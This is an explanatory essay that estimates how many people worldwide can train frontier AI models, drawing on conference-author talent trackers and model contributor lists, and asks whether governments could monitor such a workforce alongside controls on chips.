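# How many people can build frontier general AI, and whether so few could be monitored

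## What it takes to train a frontier model, and who should be counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The laboratories that train such models, most of them companies, need very large numbers of specialised computer chips, enormous amounts of text and other data, and staff who know how to use both. Proposals to limit the most advanced AI mostly concern the chips, which are physical objects that few firms can make, and a building full of them is hard to hide. The staff have had less attention, but their number matters too, because a government might keep track of a few hundred specialists at a handful of employers but could hardly track several hundred thousand spread across universities and firms on every continent.

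Which of those situations is closer to the truth depends on what we expect the people to be able to do, which in turn depends on what the work involves.

### The stages of a training effort

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, divides development into stages. Some stages mainly require labour, while others mainly require compute, the computing power that developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

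The first stage is preparing the data. Staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each kind to use. This requires data engineers who are as careful as statisticians about drawing conclusions. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described this work in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of six openly released models. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text. It chose its data mixture by predicting how a full-sized model would score on standard tests, because it did not trust the scores of small trial models to carry over.

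In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm corrects the parameters after each batch of predictions. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge and accounts for most of the cost of the final training run. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nobody can afford to repeat such a run several times to find the best settings, so researchers choose them beforehand by testing small models and extrapolating. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate (the size of each correction) fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters in use. A model using four times as many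 parameters therefore needs corrections about half the size. Like experimental physicists, the people who do this work have to know which small-scale results will hold at a larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruits for it under headings such as model architecture, algorithms and optimisers.

Keeping the machines running is a separate skill. Engineers must divide one model among thousands of chips so that the chips spend little time waiting for one another, and at that scale some hardware is always failing. The K2 Team saved a copy of its model about every 250 steps and wrote a monitor that checked the training error every half hour. If the error stayed too high, the monitor restarted the run from an earlier copy. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because it could not get enough compute in one, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains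 in an interview excerpted in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI's staff built systems to tell whether a problem came from a broken chip, corrupted data or a mistake in their own code. Anthropic's job advertisement for this kind of work, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, describes an ideal candidate who wants to split the time about evenly between research and engineering, can trace a fault from the network hardware up to the mathematics of training, and will be on call during launches.

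Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Staff fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards success. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, for areas such as web search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one. Bengio and colleagues class post-training as highly labour-intensive and only moderately compute-intensive, though artificial data are reducing the labour. Some scoring uses a second model that predicts human preferences, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* describes a job building this system, from collecting human feedback to producing the finished scorer.

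Developers evaluate models throughout training, and this is harder than it looks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Nvidia on mid-training, a stage that most frontier developers now insert between pre-training and post-training. Quick tests of a base model did not reliably predict its performance after post-training, so the researchers put every candidate through a short, fixed round of fine-tuning and tested the result.

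The stages that use the most chips don't necessarily employ the most people. The K2 Team lists 30 of its core contributors under post-training data, 20 under evaluation and 13 under pre-training machine learning and infrastructure, with many people on more than one list.

### What "able to build it" means

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developing GPT-4 took "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort". He later asked the engineers behind GPT-4.5 how many people it would take to build GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, said five to ten, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. Both figures can be right, because the smaller team would start with OpenAI's software, its clusters and the lessons of a later research programme, while the original team had to supply all of this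 itself. The smaller team would also know that it can be done, which their colleague Daniel Selsam called "a huge cheat code".

So a count of people "able to build" a model has to specify which model and what the builders start with. The frontier also moves quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Even competent teams can be working far below the frontier. Training the K2 Team's largest model took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The largest known run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 listing, xAI's Grok 4,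 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about two hundred times as many. Completing the smaller run takes considerable ability, but it doesn't establish that the same people could complete the larger one.

Role also matters, so four groups need separate counts. A *leader* is someone an investor or a state could give a very large computing budget to, and who could direct a whole training effort with it. A *core contributor* is someone whose technical work recurs across a laboratory's main models. A *contributor* can do useful technical work in a frontier training effort, and a *potential entrant* has a background that would let them become a contributor within a year or two. Leaders are a subset of core contributors, who are a subset of contributors. Potential entrants are outside all three groups and are presumably far more numerous.

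The credits of a single model give only a rough guide to these tiers. The K2 Team names 77 core contributors and 17 others, and lists two people under "Concept, Design, and Leadership". But a core contributor to one release may have done nothing on the release before it, and someone who led a team of that size might or might not cope with a budget two hundred times larger. Good software makes the tiers even harder to separate. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how someone outside the core post-training team ran the first post-training stages of one model alone, using shared tools that let any of the company's researchers copy and adapt an earlier run. That person counts as a contributor inside the company, but might be a potential entrant without the tools.

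Whether monitoring looks feasible can depend on which tier is counted. If no effort can succeed without a leader, very few people may need to be monitored. But if a group of ordinary contributors could train a frontier model using good tools and published recipes, counting only leaders would make monitoring look easier than it is.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that documents do not fully convey. In model training, it includes knowing how to judge ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's staff, in the interview excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, say that when a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. They also describe tracking down a crash that occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss. The K2 Team had to make a similar judgement about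 batch size, the amount of text the model processes between corrections. The team started near the published figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and tried half that amount on three small models. Training error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but on text the models had not seen, the gain was about 1 per cent for one model and less for another, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the batch. Anyone can now read about that decision, but reading about it does not teach them when such thin evidence is good enough.

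Much of the knowledge outsiders lack is secret rather than tacit. Singhal and colleagues note that developers have published little about how they build the mid-training stage, and then publish a recipe for it. Once written down, such knowledge can spread quickly. Anthropic tells applicants for its pre-training post that the institutional knowledge they acquire there "can't be easily transferred", but this is recruitment copy and doesn't distinguish tacit knowledge from confidential knowledge. If most of the missing knowledge is tacit, the pool of capable people can grow only as fast as newcomers find positions working with experienced people and large clusters, whereas a leak or a few departures could enlarge it at once if most of it is secret.

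### Why anyone would count people as well as chips

Compute controls are rules that limit or monitor AI development through its chips and data centres. They rest on a calculation of how many chips a training run needs, which is the run's total operations divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available. A good data-centre chip from 2023 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would therefore need about 160,000 such chips for three months.

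Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that verification is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². On the same assumptions, a three-month run would need about 320 chips to reach the upper limit and three or four chips to reach the lower one.

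Better algorithms erode such limits, because they reduce the operations needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that training models to reason step by step cuts the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. The total compute used in development may not have fallen, since the experiments behind such methods use more and more of it. Still, a tenfold saving would reduce 160,000 chips to 16,000, and a thousandfold saving would reduce them to 160, which is twenty ordinary eight-chip servers and would fit in a small room. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their upper limit to grow more capable every year. For this reason, among others, their treaty also restricts research into algorithms, which means it has to cover the people who do that research.

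Brain-like AGI, which remains hypothetical, is the most discussed way that building frontier AI might come to need far fewer chips. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can work out unfamiliar problems and get things done across the range of tasks that human adults handle. Brain-like AGI is AGI whose main learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain. Developers might arrive at it by studying neuroscience or by finding the same methods independently. Such a system need not simulate the brain neuron by neuron or have human motives. Using "neural networks" does not make today's models brain-like, because those networks only loosely resemble biological neurons. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so some researchers expect brain-like AGI to need little hardware. The people best placed to build it might include neuroscientists whom a census of AI laboratories would miss.

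At present, skill does not substitute for chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much of it. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, so even the search for better algorithms needs chips. The case for counting people would be strongest if compute stopped being the main constraint and skilled people became the scarcer input.

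These people would be harder to control than chips. Only one laboratory can use a given chip at a time, but an engineer can teach a colleague a skill and still have it. Methods also spread between laboratories without anyone changing jobs. Epoch AI lists gossip and reconstruction from public information as routes, alongside staff moves. Chips have serial numbers and come from a few factories, while universities in dozens of countries train new specialists every year. People also have rights, so although customs officers can stop chips at a border, a liberal state cannot ordinarily forbid an engineer to resign, emigrate or discuss mathematics with friends.

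### Size and concentration

The difficulty of identifying contributors depends partly on how many organisations employ them. If 1,000 contributors work for five firms with 200 each, a government can identify them by asking five personnel departments. If they work for 200 organisations with five each, it first has to find all 200 organisations. Economists measure this concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the employers' shares. The index is 0.2 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, and these are also the chances that two names drawn at random (with replacement) share an employer.

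Concentrating a pool can also increase the risk, because each of the five firms already has a full team on its premises. Members of a scattered pool would have to come together before they could attempt a large training run, and somebody might notice. A group of five people would be far too small by the standard of *K2-Horizon*, which had 77 core contributors. This protection would disappear if someone found a method that needed only five people.

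An index can also hide the people who matter most. If four firms employ 240 contributors each and the remaining 40 work alone, the index rises to 0.23. The pool then looks more concentrated than the five-firm pool, even though it now includes 40 people whom no employer could account for.

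## Counting the authors of conference papers

AI researchers who publish are the easiest to count. Laboratories seldom disclose who works for them, but conference papers list their authors' names and employers, and most authors also post their career histories online. The leading AI conferences matter more than most journals in the field and reject most submissions. Several organisations have therefore treated acceptance at one of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), as a sign that a researcher is among the top in the field.

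Before these counts existed, people often quoted a 2017 estimate by Element AI, a company in Montreal, that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the skills for serious AI research. Such an estimate depends heavily on what "serious" means. Counting authors at least uses a test that outsiders can repeat.

### How a talent tracker works

MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied the Chinese economy until it closed in 2025, developed the method. It first analysed NeurIPS 2018, attributing about 9 per cent of the most elite research and about 25 per cent of the tier below to Chinese-born authors (MacroPolo, 2019). MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of authors with a first degree from China had grown nearly tenfold in a decade. MacroPolo then published two editions of its Global AI Talent Tracker, covering conferences in 2019 and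 2022.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the procedure. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 of the 10,411 papers submitted in 2022. MacroPolo's staff randomly selected 186 of the accepted papers and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded where each author earned a first degree, as a proxy for country of origin, and where the author earned the highest graduate degree. They also recorded each author's current employer, the countries where the author works and the employer is headquartered, and whether the author was still a graduate student.

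Someone at Tencent's American office therefore counts as working in the United States for a Chinese company. If an author lists two employers, MacroPolo goes by the e-mail address on the paper. These cases are not rare. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the career of Kaiming He, who did his most cited work at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He is now tenured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has a second position at Google DeepMind. Under the same rules, his Beijing work would count as research in China for an American firm, and his next paper could count for either MIT or Google.

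MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. This follows from the sample of 186 papers, since 1.96 × √(0.25/186) is about 0.07. If the 867 authors had been sampled independently, the margin would be closer to 3 points, but co-authors often share an employer, so each additional name on a paper adds little information. For the papers that the conference picked for talks, roughly the top 2 per cent, MacroPolo looked up every author (955 people in 2022), so the figures for that group have no sampling error.

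### The 2025 edition

Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the project after MacroPolo closed and published a third edition, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. NeurIPS had accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for 2025. This time the data came from OpenReview rather than from searching LinkedIn by hand, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. OpenReview is the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the entries and people checked the results. The sample consists of the 10,280 authors (40 per cent of the total) whose undergraduate and graduate records were both complete.

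Of these, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 per cent, according to the same study. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, gives the head counts as 4,174 people in China, 3,514 in the United States, 706 in Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in Britain and 271 in Singapore.

Counting authors by country of origin tilts the balance further towards China, which supplied 57 per cent, up from 46 per cent in 2022. The American share fell from 20 to 13 per cent. Of the authors with a Chinese first degree, 69 per cent now work in China, up from 57 per cent three years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rise to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The share who stay is higher in the United States (89 per cent) and South Korea (77 per cent), and lower in Europe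 (60 per cent).

Even so, the United States remains the main destination for researchers who move. It gained 2,300 from elsewhere and lost 155, while China gained 118 and lost 1,847. Subtracting the arrivals from the American total of 3,514 leaves about 1,200 American-educated researchers. About 1,250 of the arrivals took their first degree in China, so the American pool contains slightly more people of Chinese than American origin.

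The ranking of institutions also changed. In 2022 Google ranked first and Tsinghua University second, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. In 2025 the order was Peking University, Tsinghua, South Korea's KAIST, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, MIT, Stanford and then Google, followed by two more Chinese universities and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Google was the only company left in the top ten. Two Singaporean universities entered the top twenty, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the published list.

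The Economist separately applied MacroPolo's method to the same conference, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 per cent of the authors were at Chinese organisations and 32 per cent at American ones.

| Conference and source | Authors sampled | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
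| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 42% | 28% | nearly half |
| 2022, as restated by the Carnegie Endowment | about 3,150 (inferred) | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | almost 4,000 | 32% | 37% | 51% |

NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States rose by around 60 per cent even though its share fell, and the number working in China more than tripled. For anyone tracking these people, that growth may matter more than which country is ahead.

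### Following the same people for six years

A tracker compares different people at each conference, so it can't show whether individuals move. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, went back to the 2019 sample of 675 authors, exactly 100 of whom had earned a first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

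The Economist also found that the share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had gone home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. This figure and Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 per cent stay-rate concern different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 people who had already settled in the United States, whereas The Economist's figure includes younger researchers who finished their degrees later and faced a different choice. Both can hold if the established generation is staying and a growing share of the next is going home. Sheehan and Zhuang's group is small, but the 95 per cent range for their stay-rate is roughly 79 to 92 per cent, which still rules out a mass departure.

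Many of the 87 who stayed in the country moved from universities to companies during those six years. At the end, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. A 2019 register of where these researchers worked would soon have been out of date, even though most of the people on it had not moved abroad.

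### Sampling, secrecy and the American decline

China's rise in these counts is large, but it is less clear how much of it reflects a change in who can do advanced AI work. One reason is that the sources disagree about the 2022 baseline. Sheehan and Zhuang give the American share that year as 42 per cent, as does the second tracker, but the 2025 edition gives 46. The 헤럴드경제 미주판 report gives the number of Chinese graduates in the 2022 data as 1,460, which exceeds MacroPolo's whole sample of 867. If those 1,460 made up 46.3 per cent of the total, the total was about 3,150, so the Carnegie team apparently rebuilt the baseline from a larger set of authors, which may explain the difference.

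The American share fell by 8 points with the older baseline, only slightly more than MacroPolo's margin of error, and by 12 points with the restated one. China's share rose by 13 or 14 points with either baseline, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The larger 2025 sample has its own weakness. Its 10,280 authors were not drawn at random, so the sample's size does not make it representative. They were the people who had filled in their OpenReview histories, and the other 15,397 may differ from them. If only 30 per cent of the others worked in China, the true Chinese share would be 34 per cent. The Economist did sample at random, and its ratio of Chinese to American researchers (1.16 to 1) is close to the Carnegie ratio (1.19 to 1). Taken alone, its five-point gap could be sampling error, since it sampled only 600 papers. But The Wire China (2026) reports that AI World, a project that maps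 the AI industry, examined every accepted paper and also put China ahead. China's lead in NeurIPS authorship is therefore probably real.

Google's fall from first place in 2022 to seventh on the Carnegie list may overstate its decline. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI World team took the affiliations from all the accepted papers. In that ranking Tsinghua came first and Google second, according to KrASIA. AI World's list may be the closer comparison with 2022, because MacroPolo had also ranked institutions using all accepted papers, dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Company researchers may have been less likely to complete their OpenReview profiles, which would push Google down the Carnegie list. The conference also more than doubled in size, so a company that published as many papers as in 2022 would have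 lost more than half of its share.

Google has also become more secretive. In April 2025, shortly before that year's conference submission deadline, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some of its research. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the rules include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers today. Those papers introduced the design that underlies almost all current language models, and the main one appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. An embargo moves a paper into a later year's count, but a refusal removes it, along with any author who has no other paper at the conference. The stricter rules may also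 have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who want to publish, according to the talent-data firm Zeki, whose analysis Fortune (2026) reports. Researchers who leave for another American laboratory reduce Google's count of authors but not the country's.

Secrecy might account for China's lead over the United States, but probably not for most of the drop in the American share since 2022. China's lead in the 2025 sample is 660 people, which scales up to about 1,650 among all 25,677 authors. The lead would disappear if secrecy had removed that many American-based researchers from the count and no Chinese ones. To explain the whole drop in the American share, secrecy would have to have removed about 5,900 more people in 2025 than in 2022, or about 3,500 with the older baseline. For comparison, The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of them in marketing and design.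 Three or four lists of that length would cancel China's lead, which is plausible given how many American laboratories there are. Explaining the whole drop would take seven to twelve such lists, all made up of people who would otherwise have published at NeurIPS, which is harder to believe.

Incentives in China, by contrast, favour publishing. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies release more of their models openly, which may make publishing easier. Politics could distort the next count further. The Wire China reports that in March 2026 NeurIPS announced it would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. Enforcing such a rule could lower China's share even if no researcher moved or became less skilled.

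### From authors to contributors

A NeurIPS paper shows that someone can find a new result in machine learning and persuade expert reviewers of its value. It doesn't necessarily show that they can run large clusters or judge small trial runs, and the engineers who can may have no reason to publish, or no permission to. Many of the authors work on theory, or on methods they have tested only on small models.

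Many are also students, because the trackers count doctoral students at a country's universities as "working" there. Digital Science, a data firm that counts active AI researchers more broadly, finds that students make up 47 per cent of China's researchers and about 30 per cent of those in the West, according to The Economist. Most of these students would be potential entrants rather than contributors.

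The balance between countries also depends on how selective the measure is. Digital Science counts 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, a ratio of more than three to one. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio is about 1.2 to one. In MacroPolo's first analysis, Chinese-born authors were similarly less prominent at the very top than in the tier below. The trackers cannot establish whether this pattern extends to frontier laboratories, with most staff based in the United States, because they have no data on people who do not publish.

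Figures for individual laboratories vary too much to help. By The Economist's count, about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors based in America have a first degree from China. Among GPT-5 contributors, 15 per cent had any degree from a Chinese institution, while half of the researchers in Meta's new superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list. OpenAI's list includes non-technical staff, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) counts the people named on one Chinese laboratory's papers about its own models, a method that gets closer to those who trained them.

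Conference data are more useful for estimating the number of potential entrants. NeurIPS alone had 25,677 authors in one year, and it rejected about three quarters of the papers it received. If half of those authors qualified, there would be almost 13,000 potential entrants, more than Element AI estimated for the whole field in 2017. Including other conferences, earlier years and people who never publish would raise the figure. So would including new graduates, since one country awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020. There are therefore at least tens of thousands of potential entrants, and the number is growing quickly.

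These people are spread across many employers. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports a count of 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. The three largest employers were the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 3,453, Tsinghua with 2,667 and Peking University with 2,123, while Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633. Even if every remaining employer were as large as Peking University, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for five equal firms. The true figure is probably nearer 0.01. A government that wanted to monitor this group would have to deal with hundreds of institutions, many of them universities.

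The same data give only a loose upper estimate of the number of contributors. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 researchers still in the United States, 41 of whom worked for companies. If the sample is representative, about 8,800 of the 2025 authors would be in the United States, and at the same proportion about 4,100 of them would work for companies. Many of those companies train no frontier models, and even at Google or Meta plenty of researchers work on something else. The number of contributors among published authors based in the United States is therefore likely to be well below 4,000. However, this estimate leaves out everyone who does not publish, and its proportion comes from an older group with one national background.

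No adjustment of this kind can produce a count of leaders. Talent trackers record degrees and employers, and neither shows who could direct a whole training effort. Someone who spends the year directing such an effort may not write a conference paper. Yang Zhilin was among the ten researchers in the 2019 group who later went to China. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. In the 2019 data he was one of 675 authors, and nothing in his entry distinguished him from the other 99 Chinese-educated researchers then at American institutions.

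## Counting the people behind individual models

Most authors of conference papers have never worked on a frontier model. Developers often publish a technical report when they release a model, and many of these reports end with a list of the model's contributors. These lists are the closest thing to a public record of who worked on a training effort. Multiplying the length of a typical list by the number of laboratories gives a rough estimate of how many people do this work worldwide.

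### Who gets onto a list

Each developer makes its own rules about credit. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The institute credits anyone who contributed directly to the models, related products or the release, and reserves the title of core contributor for people whose work was sustained and critical to the project. It also sorts the authors by role, and many people have several roles. The groups for training methods, data acquisition, data curation and technical leadership have 43 entries between them but only 28 different people. Adding up the sizes of a laboratory's teams could therefore overstate its staff by about half.

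Broad counting rules also include people who could not help to train a model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the papers of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which credited 197 people with V3, the basis for its R1 model: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data labelling, 17 in business and compliance, and two in mixed roles. OpenAI's list for GPT-5, as noted earlier, includes marketing and design staff. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which covers Google's family of open models, lists DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as a contributor, though he presumably did no hands-on training work.

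Other omissions make lists too short. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) thanks seven teams at Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, without naming their members. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and mentioned 53 other people who had labelled data or worked on business, compliance and design. Zegart and Johnston found that 40 of those 53 were listed as authors on later papers, so part of DeepSeek's apparent growth came from a change in its rules for listing authors. Outside contractors who write or grade training examples rarely appear on any list, and developers of closed models often publish no names.

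### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, found 223 different names on the five main papers that DeepSeek had published by early 2025. They then looked up each person in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that records where authors worked when they published. It had profiles for 211 of them and listed employers or universities for 201.

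Thirty-one people, whom the study calls the Key Team, appeared on all five papers. Another 50 appeared on four papers, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had risen to 356, but the Key Team, now defined as the people on all seven papers, still had 31 members.

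The update found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2 per cent a year earlier. Eighty authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also returned to China. A longer stay did not make authors more likely to remain.

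American records would therefore be a poor basis for a register of DeepSeek's staff. They would contain nothing about more than half of these people, and the rest mostly stayed briefly and were scattered across the country. Of the 49 with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had stayed for only one year. The 49 had connections to 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had hosted more than three of them.

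These career histories probably contain mistakes. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a catalogue can easily merge two of them into one profile. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston and a maker of fuel cells. They place Dejian Yang, one of R1's core contributors, at the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug-research company. Some of these affiliations probably belong to other people. The update gives more reason to suspect errors, because the number of authors with known affiliations rose by 70 and the number with an American one rose by 31. Either DeepSeek's newer staff have far more American experience than its earlier staff, or the catalogue has mixed more of other people's careers into their profiles. Such errors mostly give researchers foreign experience that they don't have, so the true share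 who never left China is probably above 53.5 per cent.

### Whether the core is really 31 people

The count of 31 depends heavily on which papers the study includes. One of the first five was about a specialised coding model and had only 39 authors, so the Key Team could not have exceeded 39 members, however many people were central to the company. Including everyone who missed only one of the five papers raises the count to 81.

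The rule also excludes newcomers. Someone who joined in 2025 and designed half of V4 could never enter the Key Team because they missed the early papers. Each new paper can only shrink the group, and it should have shrunk by 2026, because Fuli Luo, one of the original 31, is missing from the author list in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That leaves at most 30. The update used a stricter test for including authors and may also have matched some names differently. The discrepancy is small, but it means a steady figure of 31 does not show that DeepSeek's core has stopped growing.

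DeepSeek has grown fast. It credited 105 people in research and engineering with V2 in May 2024 and 148 with V3 that December. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 270, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which followed about five months later, lists 465, along with about 126 people in business and compliance. V4.1-Flash is a deliberately compact model that uses at most 16 billion parameters at a time, so difficulty doesn't explain the 195 additional research and engineering names. They mainly reflect a larger company, or one that had become more generous with credit, so the list doesn't show the minimum number of people needed for the job.

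Despite this growth, 27 of the 31 people in the 2025 Key Team are still on the V4.1-Flash list, and none of the 27 is marked as having left. Two of them are now listed under business and compliance. One of these two, Yanhong Xu, was earlier credited with both engineering and data labelling, so even a Key Team member may not be able to train a model.

### Core teams elsewhere

Several other developers, including Xiaomi, Alibaba and Zhipu, identify their core contributors. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names 38 core contributors and at least 64 others for Alibaba's model, which handles speech and video as well as text. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists core contributors separately for a model from Zhipu, a Beijing company now listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas.

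| Model | Developer | Core contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 18 | Zegart and Johnston |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | 38 | Han and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 48 | Ge and colleagues |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 57 | Xiao and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | 77 | K2 Team |

The median is 48, and DeepSeek's recurring core of 31 to 81 people is in a similar range. This agreement is somewhat informative because the five developers differ greatly in size. However, each developer defines "core" itself, and Alibaba's figure covers only one of its many models.

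The full lists of names vary much more in length. At the small end, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 people for a Korean model built with government support: 18 model engineers, 20 data engineers, two people who ran the computers and three in business and compliance. The list doesn't show that such a team could reach the frontier. Poolside, which makes the Laguna models, credits just over 80 researchers and engineers. OpenAI named 265 people in the safety document for o1, its first reasoning model, and 483 for GPT-5. Google's list for Gemma 4 has 88 names between Aagnes and Hauth alone, so the whole list probably has more than 200. Gemma is Google's open family of models, separate from its main family, Gemini.

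This evidence is weakest for the most capable American models. Four of the five core teams in the table are Chinese, and the fifth is in Abu Dhabi. The two OpenAI lists give no comparable count of the core team.

### How many laboratories are near the frontier

If we guess that there are 15 laboratories, 31 core people at each gives 465 people in the world, while 356 authors at each gives 5,340. The guess of 15 can be checked against evidence on compute and performance.

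By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risks. Twelve developers had made them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States; ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China; Mistral in France; and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Most developers of closed models do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI often inferred it from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

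A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to pass every year, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also uses a relative test that counts a model as near the frontier if it took more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Historically the median has been only three such models a year, but Epoch AI's central projection rises to 11 by 2030. The largest run on the mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Five developers, all American, had a model estimated to exceed a tenth of that: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta qualified only through a model it was still training.

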